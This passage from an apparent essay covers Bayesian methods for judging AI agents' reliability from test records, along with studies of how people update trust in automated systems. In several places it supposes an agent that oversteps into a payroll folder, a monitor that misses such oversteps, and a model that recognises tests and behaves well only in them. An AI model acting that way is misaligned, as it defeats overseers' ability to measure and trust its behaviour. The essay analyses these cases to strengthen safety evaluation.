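The 75% depends more on the number of earlier products than on how long each one ran. Littlewood and Wright conjecture that, as the records get longer, k flawless products support a chance of k/(k + 1) that the next will do equally well. However long its record, each earlier product is only one example of how products in the family turn out. But some of their priors gave much higher forecasts. A reviewer who assumed that the family's average failure rate was at most one in ten million was 99.97% sure of the fourth product before seeing any records.

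This is a problem for Ruth, who counted her experience with two earlier versions as 400 tasks by the new one. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, warn that treating different products as if they shared one failure rate gives optimistic results. Under their conjecture, even two very long flawless records would support only about a two-thirds chance that the new version does equally well. Ruth could reply that she has reason to expect the new version to be more reliable, because it has fewer tools and so fewer ways to overstep. That may be a good argument, but the safety case then has to defend the claim about tools, and her 400 tasks contribute little to the case.

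The 1996 report applies the same model to a single product that moves to a new environment. If the company tests its agent in a simulated office and then connects it to the real one, the test record is, strictly speaking, evidence about a similar case. By the same conjecture, one long flawless record in one environment supports only a 50% chance of an equally long flawless record in another.

### Asserting only part of a prior

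Few reviewers can say how plausible they find every possible failure rate, but they may be able to defend one statement about the rate. Much of the research on how to use such statements comes from the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's emergency shutdown software was originally allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported that limit, and regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware backup.

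At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that people were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as the true figure. Nobody recorded how confident they were. (Later testing did support the 1 in 1,000.)

Bishop and colleagues asked whether this kind of reasoning is ever valid. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and will say nothing more. The least favourable prior consistent with that belief puts 99% probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or just over 1%. The remaining 1% of doubt accounts for almost all of that chance, so 99% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 doesn't justify treating even 1 in 1,000 as certain.

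Testing shrinks this doubt quickly. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, takes every prior that fits the reviewer's statement, updates each with the test record, and reports the least favourable result. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the invoice agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Before any tests, the worst case is a 10.1% chance of failure on the next task, which assumes that the agent always fails if the reviewer is wrong. Fifty clean tests rule out that assumption, because an agent that always fails could not have passed them.

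If the doubtful 10% sits at some failure rate q, and the other 90% stays at 1 in 1,000, the chance that the next task fails is

[0.9 × 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.001 + 0.1 × (1 − q)⁵⁰ × q] / [0.9 × 0.999⁵⁰ + 0.1 × (1 − q)⁵⁰].

When q is 10%, this gives 0.11%, because an agent that bad would probably have failed a test. When q is 1%, it gives 0.16%. The maximum is 0.18%, when q is about 2.1%, which is high enough to do damage but low enough that the agent would have had a fair chance of passing. Strigini (2023) explains in workshop slides that even if a system belongs to "the unlucky 10%", a growing record of safe operation shows that it can't be very bad.

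The least favourable prior depends on the question. For the chance that the next 1,000 runs are all clean, the worst failure rate q is about 0.4%, because agents with that rate usually pass 50 tests but nearly always fail at least once in 1,000 runs. The table compares this reviewer with one who has a uniform prior and one who assumes only a 50% chance that the failure rate is exactly zero.

| Reviewer's starting point | Chance of 1,000 clean runs before testing | After 50 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 clean tests |
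|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.1% | 4.9% | 50% | 91% |
| 90% sure the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, worst case | 33% | 34% | 36% | 37% |
| 50% sure the rate is zero, worst case | 50% | 56% | 83% | 97% |

Clean tests hardly help the reviewer in the second row. However many tests the agent passes, its failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000 in the worst case, and an agent with that rate has a 37% chance of 1,000 clean runs. To get a better forecast, the reviewer would have to defend a stronger statement.

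Leaving a prior partly unstated can greatly increase the testing a reviewer needs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start from the uniform prior but keep only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of failure rate, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. To be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands, a reviewer needs 4,602 failure-free tests with the full uniform prior, but 46,861 with only the three probabilities.

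The priors this method finds can look absurd, since they put all their weight on two or three exact failure rates. Salako and Muhammad reply that the partial statement, not the prior, represents what the reviewer believes. The prior shows the worst case that the statement allows. A company therefore only has to justify a few probabilities, which makes a worst-case prior the easiest of the three kinds to defend.

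It still has to give those reasons, and confidence before operation has often been misplaced. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where such assessments were badly wrong. Strigini's 2025 slides, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, say that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare "are so often wrong". His 2023 slides suggest studying how often past claims of each kind failed, and using that history to decide how much to doubt new ones. Developers of AI agents do not yet have the decades of such history that aviation and nuclear power have.

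### What a probability of perfection adds

The reviewer in the third row of the table gains much more from testing, because each clean test makes it more likely that the agent is perfect. The 56% after 50 tests is still far below the 98% that Haldane's mixed prior gave from the same starting point, because in the worst case an imperfect agent fails on only about 0.4% of tasks.

Strigini and Wright think claims of perfection deserve more attention than they get. Safety cases often rely on evidence that a team wrote and checked its software carefully. Such care makes it more likely that a program has no faults, but it doesn't show whether any remaining faults would cause failures often or rarely. The evidence therefore supports "this program probably has no dangerous faults" better than "this program fails once in ten million uses". Over a program's long life, a modest probability of having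 no faults can also give more assurance than an extremely low failure rate that nobody can demonstrate.

The usual objection is that complex software always has faults. Strigini and Wright consider perfection plausible mainly for very simple programs, and no known method guarantees it. It would be hard to argue that a language model agent with access to the payroll folder will never open it, but the company could put a small access-control program between the agent and the folder. Before any testing, a reviewer who is 90% sure that this program has no flaw can forecast at least a 90% chance that the agent will never open the folder, over any number of runs and attempts.

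A single failure can destroy a worst-case argument. Suppose the agent oversteps on its 51st test, and the reviewer has said only that there is a 90% chance that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts that 90% on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out. It can put the remaining 10% arbitrarily close to a failure rate of 100%. The worst-case chance of even one more clean run is then zero, and no number of further successes will raise it. Salako and Muhammad regard this as a warning that the reviewer has asserted too little. To avoid it, the reviewer also needs evidence that the agent is very reliable but not perfect, such as a probability that its failure rate lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

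The company might prefer to fix the agent, discard the old record and start counting again. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. With a uniform prior and the target of 46 clean demands, a single failure raises the required number of tests from 4,602 to 9,229.

### Using the average as if it were the true rate

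Many safety calculations use one number for the failure rate, usually its average. Strigini and Wright prove that, for a system with a single unknown failure rate, using the average never overestimates the chance of surviving without a failure. If the average is m, the true chance of t runs without a failure lies between (1 − m)ᵗ and 1 − m. It equals the lower figure when the failure rate is certain to be m, and the upper figure when the system either never fails or always does.

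This is because a failure rate below the average raises the chance of a long clean run by more than a rate equally far above the average lowers it. If an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, its chance of 100 clean runs is the average of 100% and 13%, or 57%. An agent whose failure rate is known to be 1% has the same average failure rate but only a 37% chance of 100 clean runs.

A regulator can therefore use the average failure rate without overestimating the chance of a clean run, so long as that average isn't too low. Conservative Bayesian inference can supply a cautious average. For the reviewer who was 90% confident of 1 in 1,000, the worst case after 50 clean tests was a 0.18% chance of failure on the next task. Treating that as the true rate gives a 17% chance of 1,000 clean runs, below the 34% from the full calculation.

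But the shortcut can be so pessimistic that it leads to the wrong choice. Strigini and Wright compare a system that fails almost exactly 1 time in 10,000 with one that is either almost perfect or almost useless, and fails 1 time in 100 on average. The first has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, and the second nearly 99%. The second system is therefore almost ten times less likely to fail over those demands, even though its average failure rate is a hundred times worse. For the same reason, a regulator who asks an expert to widen the uncertainty around an agreed average as a precaution will usually make the forecast more optimistic.

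The result also applies only to a system whose first failure ends its use. The invoice agent will probably stay in use after a mistake, so the company may care how many failures to expect. Under the uniform prior, after 50 clean tests, it should expect about 19 failures in 1,000 runs. A wider spread of possible failure rates with the same average would not reduce that number.

The guarantee can also fail when a system has several parts with uncertain failure rates. Suppose an agent causes harm only if it oversteps and a separate monitor misses it. The two failure rates are equally likely to be both 0 or both 2%, and for any given rates the two fail independently. Multiplying the average rates gives a 0.01% chance of harm on each run and a 90% chance of 1,000 runs without harm, but the correct figure for 1,000 runs is 84%. Using the averages is optimistic here because the monitor is unreliable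 in exactly the cases where the agent is.

### What the binomial model assumes

All these calculations use the binomial model, which assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. A reviewer who applies the results to real use must also assume that the tests resemble that use and that the testers notice every failure. A worst-case prior protects against a badly chosen prior, but not against errors in these assumptions.

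Testers may well miss some failures. If the checking program detects only half of the invoice agent's oversteps, the 95% upper bound on the rate of overstepping after 50 clean reports is 11.6% instead of 5.8%.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine what happens when a reviewer is not certain that test outcomes are independent. They add a second unknown to the model, the chance that a failure is followed by another. At one extreme, every test has the same outcome as the first. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing any given test then has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, whether the testers run ten or ten million.

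A reviewer who allows a 5% chance that successes and failures cluster, and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate, at first gains confidence from clean tests almost as fast as one who assumes independence. Later, the worst-case confidence that the failure rate is acceptably low starts to fall, and with enough clean tests it approaches zero. This happens because a very long clean record could come from an excellent system, but also from tests that were too easy or a checker that misses failures, and the worst case assumes that the tests or the checker were at fault. Only the doubt about clustering causes this fall. Preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the reviewer also gives the system some chance of having no faults.

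There are many reasons for such doubt about AI agents. A thousand runs by copies of one model on similar invoices may amount to far fewer independent trials, as with clustered benchmark questions. The failure rate may also change, because developers replace models, rewrite instructions and add tools. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix to ordinary software can make it worse by any amount, and that only long operation without failures gives confidence that it hasn't. An agent with an updated model is a new member of the family, so its predecessor's record is evidence about a similar system.

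The assumption that tests resemble use was already hard to justify for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to infer reliability in one environment from reliability in another. A model that can recognise tests may also behave differently in them. If it does, more tests of the same kind would measure only how it behaves in tests.

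Suppose Daniel thinks there is a 5% chance that the invoice agent always recognises a test and never oversteps in one, but oversteps on 2% of real tasks. He keeps his earlier prior, Beta(2, 38), for the other 95%. An agent that always recognises tests would be certain to pass all 50, while the chance under his earlier prior was 19%. The clean record so far therefore raises his probability that the agent recognises tests from 5% to 22%. After 1,000 clean tests, it would be 97%.

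Daniel would react less strongly if he also thought the agent might be perfect. Suppose he puts a 50% chance on the agent being perfect and still puts 5% on it recognising tests. Either kind of agent would pass every test, so a perfect agent stays ten times as likely as one that recognises tests, however long the testing goes on. His forecast for 1,000 clean runs levels off at about 91%, because the agent that recognises tests oversteps on 2% of real tasks and would almost certainly fail at least once. To go higher, he needs evidence that distinguishes the two, such as records from real use or tests that the agent cannot tell apart from real work.

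## How do people turn observed successes and failures into an estimate?

Ruth and Daniel have so far followed Bayes' rule exactly, which few people do. In experiments, many people ignore a prior they have just stated, and many give the evidence too little weight. People also often give the latest result more weight than earlier ones. Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers judging simple tasks, so professional reviewers may behave differently.

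### Priors that people state and then ignore

In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) measured people's priors before giving them any evidence. They showed online volunteers a picture of a bag of red and blue chips and asked how likely it was that 0% of the chips were red, that 10% were, and so on up to 100%. The volunteers answered by setting the heights of eleven bars. They then saw five chips from the bag, four red and one blue, and set the bars again. Next, they could look at as many more chips as they liked, with four red in every five, before setting the bars a third time. In the first experiment, 107 people set the bars all three times.

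To work out how each person got from one drawing to the next, the researchers fitted a model with two weights. The weight on the prior is 1 if the person used all of the prior they had drawn, and 0 if they replaced it with a uniform prior. The weight on the evidence is how many chips each observed chip counted as. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a weight of 1 on both. Someone with a weight of 0.5 on the evidence treats four red chips and one blue as two red and half a blue, so they under-update, meaning they change their belief less than Bayes' rule prescribes.

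About half of the participants gave almost no weight to the prior they had drawn a few moments earlier. About half also gave too little weight to the evidence, but the weight a person gave to one did not help to predict the weight they gave to the other. When the researchers fitted the model to the average drawing, the weight on the prior was 0 and the weight on the evidence was 0.55, so five chips had the effect of fewer than three.

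People might ignore a prior because they had to invent it. To test this, the researchers ran two more experiments in which they gave some volunteers a prior and told them it came from an earlier participant. The table shows what people did after seeing five chips.

| Where the prior came from | Almost ignored the prior | Gave the prior nearly full weight | Gave the evidence too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
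| Experiment 1: drew their own | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Experiment 2: received one that peaked at 80% red | 39% | 3% | 39% |
| Experiment 3: drew their own | 44% | 23% | 52% |
| Experiment 3: received the average prior from experiment 1 | 26% | 41% | 71% |

The third experiment makes the fairest comparison because both groups had much the same prior on average. People who received the prior in writing were much more likely to use it, but also more likely to give the evidence too little weight. Stating a prior explicitly may therefore correct one error while making another more common. In the second experiment, the prior and the chips both pointed to 80% red, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed.

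If Ruth and Daniel behaved like the people who ignored their priors, both would discard their experience and use a uniform prior. Both would then forecast a 4.9% chance of 1,000 clean runs, down from 56% for Ruth and up from 0.7% for Daniel. If they also counted each test as 0.55 of a test, both would forecast 2.8%.

People whose priors come from months of work might well hold on to them more firmly than the volunteers, who knew nothing about the bag. Howe and colleagues also leave open why the volunteers ignored the priors they had drawn. Some may have found a uniform prior easier to work with. Others may have been less sure of their first drawing than its shape implied, which would make ignoring it partly reasonable.

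### What a single number hides

Most earlier studies asked people for one number, such as the chance that the next chip is red. Howe and colleagues show why this can mislead, using two people who both put that chance at one third. One thinks the bag is probably nearly all blue but might be nearly all red. The other thinks it is a fairly even mixture with somewhat more blue. Written with red chips first, their priors are Beta(0.25, 0.5) and Beta(2, 4). After one red chip, Bayes' rule takes the first person to 71% and the second to 43%. (The paper prints 74% for the first, but 1.25/1.75 is 71%.)

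Both people followed Bayes' rule, but a researcher who knew only that both had started at one third might conclude that the first had overreacted or that the second had updated too little.

The difference can be much larger when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers both put the chance that an agent fails its first test at 1%. One has a prior of Beta(1, 99) and regards occasional failure as normal. The other has a prior of Beta(0.01, 0.99) and believes the agent almost certainly never fails, but may well fail constantly if it fails at all. If the agent fails the first test, the first reviewer's estimate rises to 2% and the second's to just over 50%. A reviewer's initial estimate is therefore not enough to judge whether their reaction to a failure is excessive.

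### Beliefs about an AI system move about half as far

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) applied a similar test to beliefs about an AI system. Each of the 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten trials each. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures, and they varied the order of the tasks. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

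To measure how firmly each participant held their starting belief, the researchers asked before each task for the participant's estimate, and for what it would become if the assistant's next answer were right or wrong. Suppose a participant says 60%, which would become 68% after a right answer and 48% after a wrong one. These answers fit a beta prior equivalent to 2.4 successes in four trials, because a right answer would make that 3.4 in five and a wrong one 2.4 in five. The researchers could then calculate how much that person's estimate should change after each later trial.

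Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but on average only 0.52 times as far as they should have. The participant in the example would move to about 64% after a right answer, or 54% after a wrong one. When the researchers relaxed their rules about which answers to include, the figure fell to between 0.47 and 0.49. If Daniel updated at this rate, 50 clean tests would lower his estimate of the chance of failure from 5% to 3.6%, when it should fall to 2.2%.

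This measure of under-updating accounts for each person's own prior, which makes it more convincing than one that assumes everyone has the same prior. But it relies on people's guesses about how they would react. If people overestimate their reactions, part of the shortfall comes from that overestimate. Errors in the inferred priors could also make the measured reaction look smaller than it was.

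Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants whose final estimate in one task was 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher in the main analysis, and about 4 points higher in a simpler one. General optimism about AI may explain part of this, since people with more trust in automation gave higher starting estimates. It can't explain all of it, because the assistant's actual accuracy in one task also predicted people's starting estimates in the next. Accuracy no longer helped predict those estimates once the researchers accounted for people's final estimates from the earlier task, so people seem to have carried over their impressions of the assistant.

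Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because, in their view, a rational user would start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict. In Littlewood and Wright's model, described earlier, one system's record is some evidence about a similar system, and an assistant's performance on grammar may likewise be weak evidence about its performance on travel plans. The participants could not know that the researchers had fixed the three accuracy levels separately.

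Some carry-over is harder to justify. A reviewer who has seen the invoice agent write excellent summaries may also expect it to stay within its instructions, although writing well is weak evidence that it will.

### Learning at two speeds

People's estimates of a system's reliability usually depend on the order in which they see its successes and failures, whereas Bayes' rule, applied to a system with a fixed failure rate, gives the same answer for any order. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared several explanations, using data from 240 students who had classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right about the next. Each student judged up to 160 ships, and in most conditions the adviser's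 reliability changed without warning.

One candidate was the delta rule, a standard model of learning from error. After each result, the new estimate is

old estimate + α × (result − old estimate),

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, someone who thinks the adviser is 80% reliable drops to 72% after an error and rises to 82% after a correct answer. The step doesn't shrink as experience builds up, so the rule gradually forgets old results. Under Bayes' rule with a fixed failure rate, each new result counts for less as the record grows.

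The model that fitted best has two learning rates. In this model, a person keeps one estimate that changes slowly and another that changes quickly, and normally reports the slow one. If the two differ too much, which suggests that the system has changed, the person reports the fast one.

The table shows a short run using the average values for students whose adviser started out highly reliable. The starting estimate is 78%, the learning rates are 0.03 and 0.35, and the person switches when the estimates differ by more than 31 points. The last column is for a Bayesian who also starts at 78%, with a prior worth ten trials.

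| Results so far | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate the person reports | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Five correct answers | 81% | 97% | 81% | 85% |
| Then an error | 79% | 63% | 79% | 80% |
| Then another error | 76% | 41% | 41% | 75% |
| Then a correct answer | 77% | 62% | 77% | 77% |

The person's estimate barely changes after the first error, drops sharply after the second, and recovers almost fully after a single correct answer. The Bayesian estimate moves by a few points each time. If the two errors had come at the start of the run, the Bayesian estimate would still have ended at 77%, but the person's estimates along the way would have been very different.

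Strickland and colleagues found that this two-speed rule fitted the students' estimates best overall in seven of eight conditions, but the best model varied between students. For 83% of students, it was clear which model fitted best. Depending on the condition, the two-speed rule or the simple delta rule fitted best for 26% to 61% of these students, the Bayesian model with a fixed failure rate for 0% to 9%, and a model in which the person learned nothing from the results for 7% to 47%.

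The students may have had good reason to give recent results more weight. If a system's reliability can change, recent results are better evidence of its current reliability than old ones, and a Bayesian who allowed for changes would also weight them more heavily. The two-speed rule fitted the group best even when the adviser stayed 75% reliable, but nobody had told those students that its reliability would stay constant. Discounting old results makes sense when an AI agent often gets a new model, but not when all 50 tests are of one unchanged version.

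### Deciding after a handful of trials

People can also misjudge reliability by ending their observations too soon. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality as it sorted objects into two bins. The robot sorted 25%, 50% or 75% of the objects correctly. When a student felt they understood its reliability, they pressed a button, and the reliability then either stayed the same or changed to another of the three levels. The students kept watching until they felt confident about the level after the button press, then reported whether reliability had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

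They typically decided after five to seven more objects. They were right 67% of the time when the reliability had changed by 50 points, 48% of the time when it had changed by 25 points, and 36% of the time when it had not changed. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time.

A simple counting rule would have been more accurate than the students. Someone who knew that the robot started at 50% reliability could watch six more objects and report a rise after four or more successes, a fall after two or fewer, and no change after exactly three. They would be right 83% of the time if reliability had risen to 75% or fallen to 25%, and 31% of the time if it had stayed the same. The students were right 50% of the time for rises, 47% for falls and 23% for no change. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the students also had to judge the starting reliability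 for themselves. Watching for longer seems to have helped, since students who took more time tended to be more accurate.

People don't always settle for so little evidence. When volunteers in a study by Howe and colleagues could draw as many chips as they wanted, they drew about 20 on average, perhaps because each chip took only a second. But even 20 trials provide little evidence about rare failures, since an agent that fails one task in a hundred has an 82% chance of passing all 20.

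### A default prior over probabilities

Reviewers often have to judge a failure rate from memory. In 2020, the psychologists Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed a model of how people might do this, called the Bayesian sampler. In this model, a person recalls a few examples, counts the failures, and adjusts the count with a prior that is the same for every topic. The adjustment is sensible in itself, because a few examples could easily be unrepresentative.

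The generic prior is a symmetric beta distribution, Beta(b, b). If a person thinks of n examples and r of them are failures, their estimate of the chance of failure is (r + b) / (n + 2b). When b is 1, this is the rule of succession applied to remembered examples, and someone who thinks of five runs and recalls no failures would put the chance of failure at 1/7, or about 14%.

This pulls estimates of rare events towards the middle. Suppose people think of ten examples at a time, with b equal to 1, and their memories are perfectly representative. Their average estimate will be 8.4% if the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and 9.2% if it is 1 in 100. Both estimates are far too high, and they barely differ despite the tenfold difference in the true rates. The numbers are only for illustration, but the same thing happens whenever people rely on a few examples and a symmetrical prior.

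Zhu, Sanborn and Chater developed the model to explain why people's judgements about related events are often inconsistent. It also gives another explanation for estimates that look like under-updating, because a person may have changed their mind as much as their few examples justified and then adjusted their estimate towards the middle. The model applies less directly to a reviewer who has a printed count of 50 clean tests, although that reviewer may still rely on memory when asked how the agent will behave in use.

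How well a generic prior predicts depends on the processes people encounter. A small experiment on the LessWrong forum tried to test this. Its author simulated a million processes, each producing five yes-or-no results, and invited readers to predict the fifth result from the first four without knowing how he had generated the data. *Results of “Experiment on Bernoulli processes”* reports the outcomes, which the table compares with the predictions of two default priors.

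| Yes results in the first four | How often the fifth was yes | Prediction from the uniform prior | Prediction from the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 32.5% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 67.4% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 83.3% | 90.0% |

The Jeffreys prior is more accurate overall because it does much better when the first four results are identical, as they were for about half of the processes. The uniform prior does slightly better when the first four results split three to one. One reader guessed all five figures to within about two and a half points without looking at the data.

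This is weak evidence about which prior suits AI agents. The author had chosen the processes, and 70% of them came from a puzzle about a frog hopping between lily pads with randomly chosen probabilities. A different mixture could have favoured the uniform prior. He also said that the contest had not worked very well as a test of priors, because he had published so much data that readers could copy the observed frequencies. He made a more useful point about method, which is that testers can't judge a prior from one process, so they have to try it on many and check its predictions against what happens next. For AI agents, that would mean comparing predictions from short evaluations with later failures across many deployed systems.

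### Do people overreact to failures?

Researchers often report that people lose trust in a machine faster than they gain it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested this with 75 people who tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. An automated aid, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, suggested an answer on each of 40 trials. Participants rated their trust in the aid after every trial, and failures lowered trust more than successes raised it.

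That asymmetry alone does not show a bias, because Bayes' rule predicts it for any system that usually succeeds. Someone who thinks an aid is 80% reliable already expects a success and learns little from one. If their prior is worth ten trials, a success raises the estimate from 80% to 81.8%, while a failure lowers it to 72.7%, a change four times as large. If they had started at 99%, the change after a failure would be 99 times as large as the change after a success. To show overreaction, researchers would have to find an asymmetry larger than Bayes' rule predicts, and trust ratings make that hard because they don't measure estimated reliability in percentage points.

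Some of Yang and colleagues' other results are harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. A failure by the aid reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. The aid had made the same mistake either way, so the participant's final answer shouldn't affect how much the failure counts against the aid's reliability. A success raised trust more when the participant had first got the answer wrong on their own, but this could be reasonable, because being right about a hard picture is more impressive than being right about an easy one.

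Other studies had mixed results. Biswas and colleagues found that people generally reacted too little to successes and failures, but their main analysis combined the two, so it could hide a stronger reaction to failures. Furuya and colleagues expected people to notice falls in reliability sooner than rises, but the difference was small and not statistically significant.

People's reactions also depend on the kind of failure they see. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the bet and the confidence into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

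The average score fell by 3.4 points after people saw the robot fail to grip the bottle, and by 2.5 points after they saw it freeze. It fell by only 0.7 points after the robot neatly binned a stapler, and rose slightly after it binned a reusable flask. The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak, since the overall comparison did not meet the researchers' significance threshold after they corrected for multiple tests. In the flask video, 42% of viewers thought the robot had succeeded. People have to recognise a failure before they can update on it, and a smooth performance of the wrong task may not look like a failure.

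When the robot failed and then completed the task in the same video, people's scores rose about as much as if it had succeeded straight away. Scoring this way is reasonable if all that matters is whether the bottle ends up in the bin, but it would be dangerous if the failure did harm that later success could not undo. If the invoice agent opens the payroll file, closes it and then reconciles every invoice perfectly, the testers should still record a failure.

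Participants who saw only a failure also recovered their confidence quickly. After two further videos of successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. The average score was still lower for those who had seen an outright failure (3.9) than for the others (4.6). Bayes' rule predicts such a gap. With a uniform prior, the chance of success next time is 60% after one failure and two successes, and 80% after three successes. Both are above 50%, so people can bet on the robot again while still rating it lower than they would have without the failure.

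A large reaction to a failure may also come from a belief that the system might be perfect, as in the hundredfold jump calculated earlier. If so, the first failure should matter much more than later ones and the loss of confidence should last, both of which researchers can check. Suppose someone puts half of their prior on a failure rate of zero. After 50 clean tests, one failure and 50 more clean tests, they would estimate a 1.9% chance of failure, about fifty times their estimate just before the failure.

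Belief in perfection can't explain much of what Yang and colleagues observed, because they had told participants that the aid was imperfect. A 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, which Yang and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing this explanation. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump developed a fault on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after both faults. If someone began by giving a 50% chance that the pump was perfect, the first fault should raise their estimated chance of failure about fiftyfold, from 0.14% to 7.1%, but the second should raise it only from 4.9% to 7.1%. The sharp fall after the second fault therefore suggests that trust also fell for some other reason, although ratings of trust on a ten-point scale can't be compared directly with these probabilities.

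The two-speed rule is one possibility. With the average values in the table above, a person following this rule would put the chance of failure at about 0.2% after seeing 150 successes. A single failure would make the fast and slow estimates differ by just enough to trigger a switch, and the person's reported chance of failure would jump to 35%. After one more success, it would fall to 3%. Small changes in the values would remove the jump, so this is not a firm prediction, but it shows that a person could react sharply to a failure without ever having considered whether the system was perfect. That reaction would be a clear mistake if the system was known not to have changed.

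An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Reviewers would first estimate how likely it is that a system never fails, then see 50 passed tests, a failure, some more passed tests and another failure. If belief in perfection drives the reaction, the reviewers who thought perfection most likely should change their estimates most after the first failure, and should react to the second much like everyone else.

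## Does it matter what people think produced the results?

The experiments described so far used bags of chips, automated advisers and robots, each with its own record, so they can't show whether people would read the same record differently if they thought it came from another source. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) kept the record of successes and failures the same and changed only its stated source. They told some people it came from an AI model, some that it came from a human forecaster, and the rest that it came from dice.

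### One record, three sources

The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed 810 of them, after excluding the fastest and slowest 5% as planned in advance. Each participant saw the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes and, after each sequence, chose whether to "count on" the ninth outcome being a success. One randomly selected answer earned 75 pence if it was right. For the AI and human groups, a success was a correct forecast of whether a share price would rise or fall the next day. For the dice group, it was a roll that beat a threshold.

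Every sequence was paired with its inverse, which swapped successes and failures, so SSSSFSFS (S for success, F for failure) was paired with FFFFSFSF. Both switch between success and failure at the same points, so comparing a person's answers to the two isolates the effect of the success rate. A person's reaction is the share of mostly successful sequences after which they counted on another success, minus the same share for mostly unsuccessful sequences. Someone who always goes with the more common outcome has a reaction of 1, and someone who ignores it has a reaction of 0. Taking the difference largely cancels out general optimism about a source.

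| Supposed source | Average reaction to a mostly successful record | Counted on success after mostly failures | Counted on success after mostly successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecaster | 0.608 | just over 20% | about 80% |
| AI model | 0.560 | just over 20% | about 80% |
| Dice | 0.296 | about 40% | about 65% |

(The last two columns are approximate estimates from a statistical model.)

People reacted about twice as strongly to forecasts as to dice, and every test confirmed this difference. The difference in reactions to AI and human forecasters is much less certain. It was not significant in a rank test that used one reaction score per person (p was about 0.19), but it was significant in a regression on all 19,440 choices (p < 0.001). In the regression, a mostly successful record multiplied the odds of counting on success by about 19 for a human forecaster, 14 for an AI and 3.6 for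 dice.

Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human", somewhere between a person and a mechanical process. I would put less weight on the regression than they do. It accounts for differences in how often people count on success in general, but not in how strongly they react to a record. Each person saw only one source, so if one group happened to contain more people who react strongly, that difference could appear in the regression as an effect of the source. It is safer to conclude that people treated AI forecasts much like human ones and very differently from dice.

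### Should the dice group have reacted more?

Past rolls were informative even though dice have no memory, because the dice group did not know the threshold. The instructions explained that it stayed fixed within a sequence and could change between sequences, and participants had to answer a quiz question about this before they could start. Six successes in eight rolls suggest a low threshold, which makes another success more likely, so a weak reaction to the record is less sensible than it might seem.

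Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, and a roll succeeds if it exceeds the threshold. The chance of success, p, is then 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 or 0. The chance of a particular sequence with six successes and two failures is p⁶(1 − p)². For the six thresholds, these chances are in the ratio 15,625 : 16,384 : 6,561 : 1,024 : 25 : 0. Averaging the six values of p with these weights gives a 70% chance that the next roll succeeds. After two successes in eight, the chance is 30%. Some sequences had five or three successes, and for those the chances are 60% and 40%.

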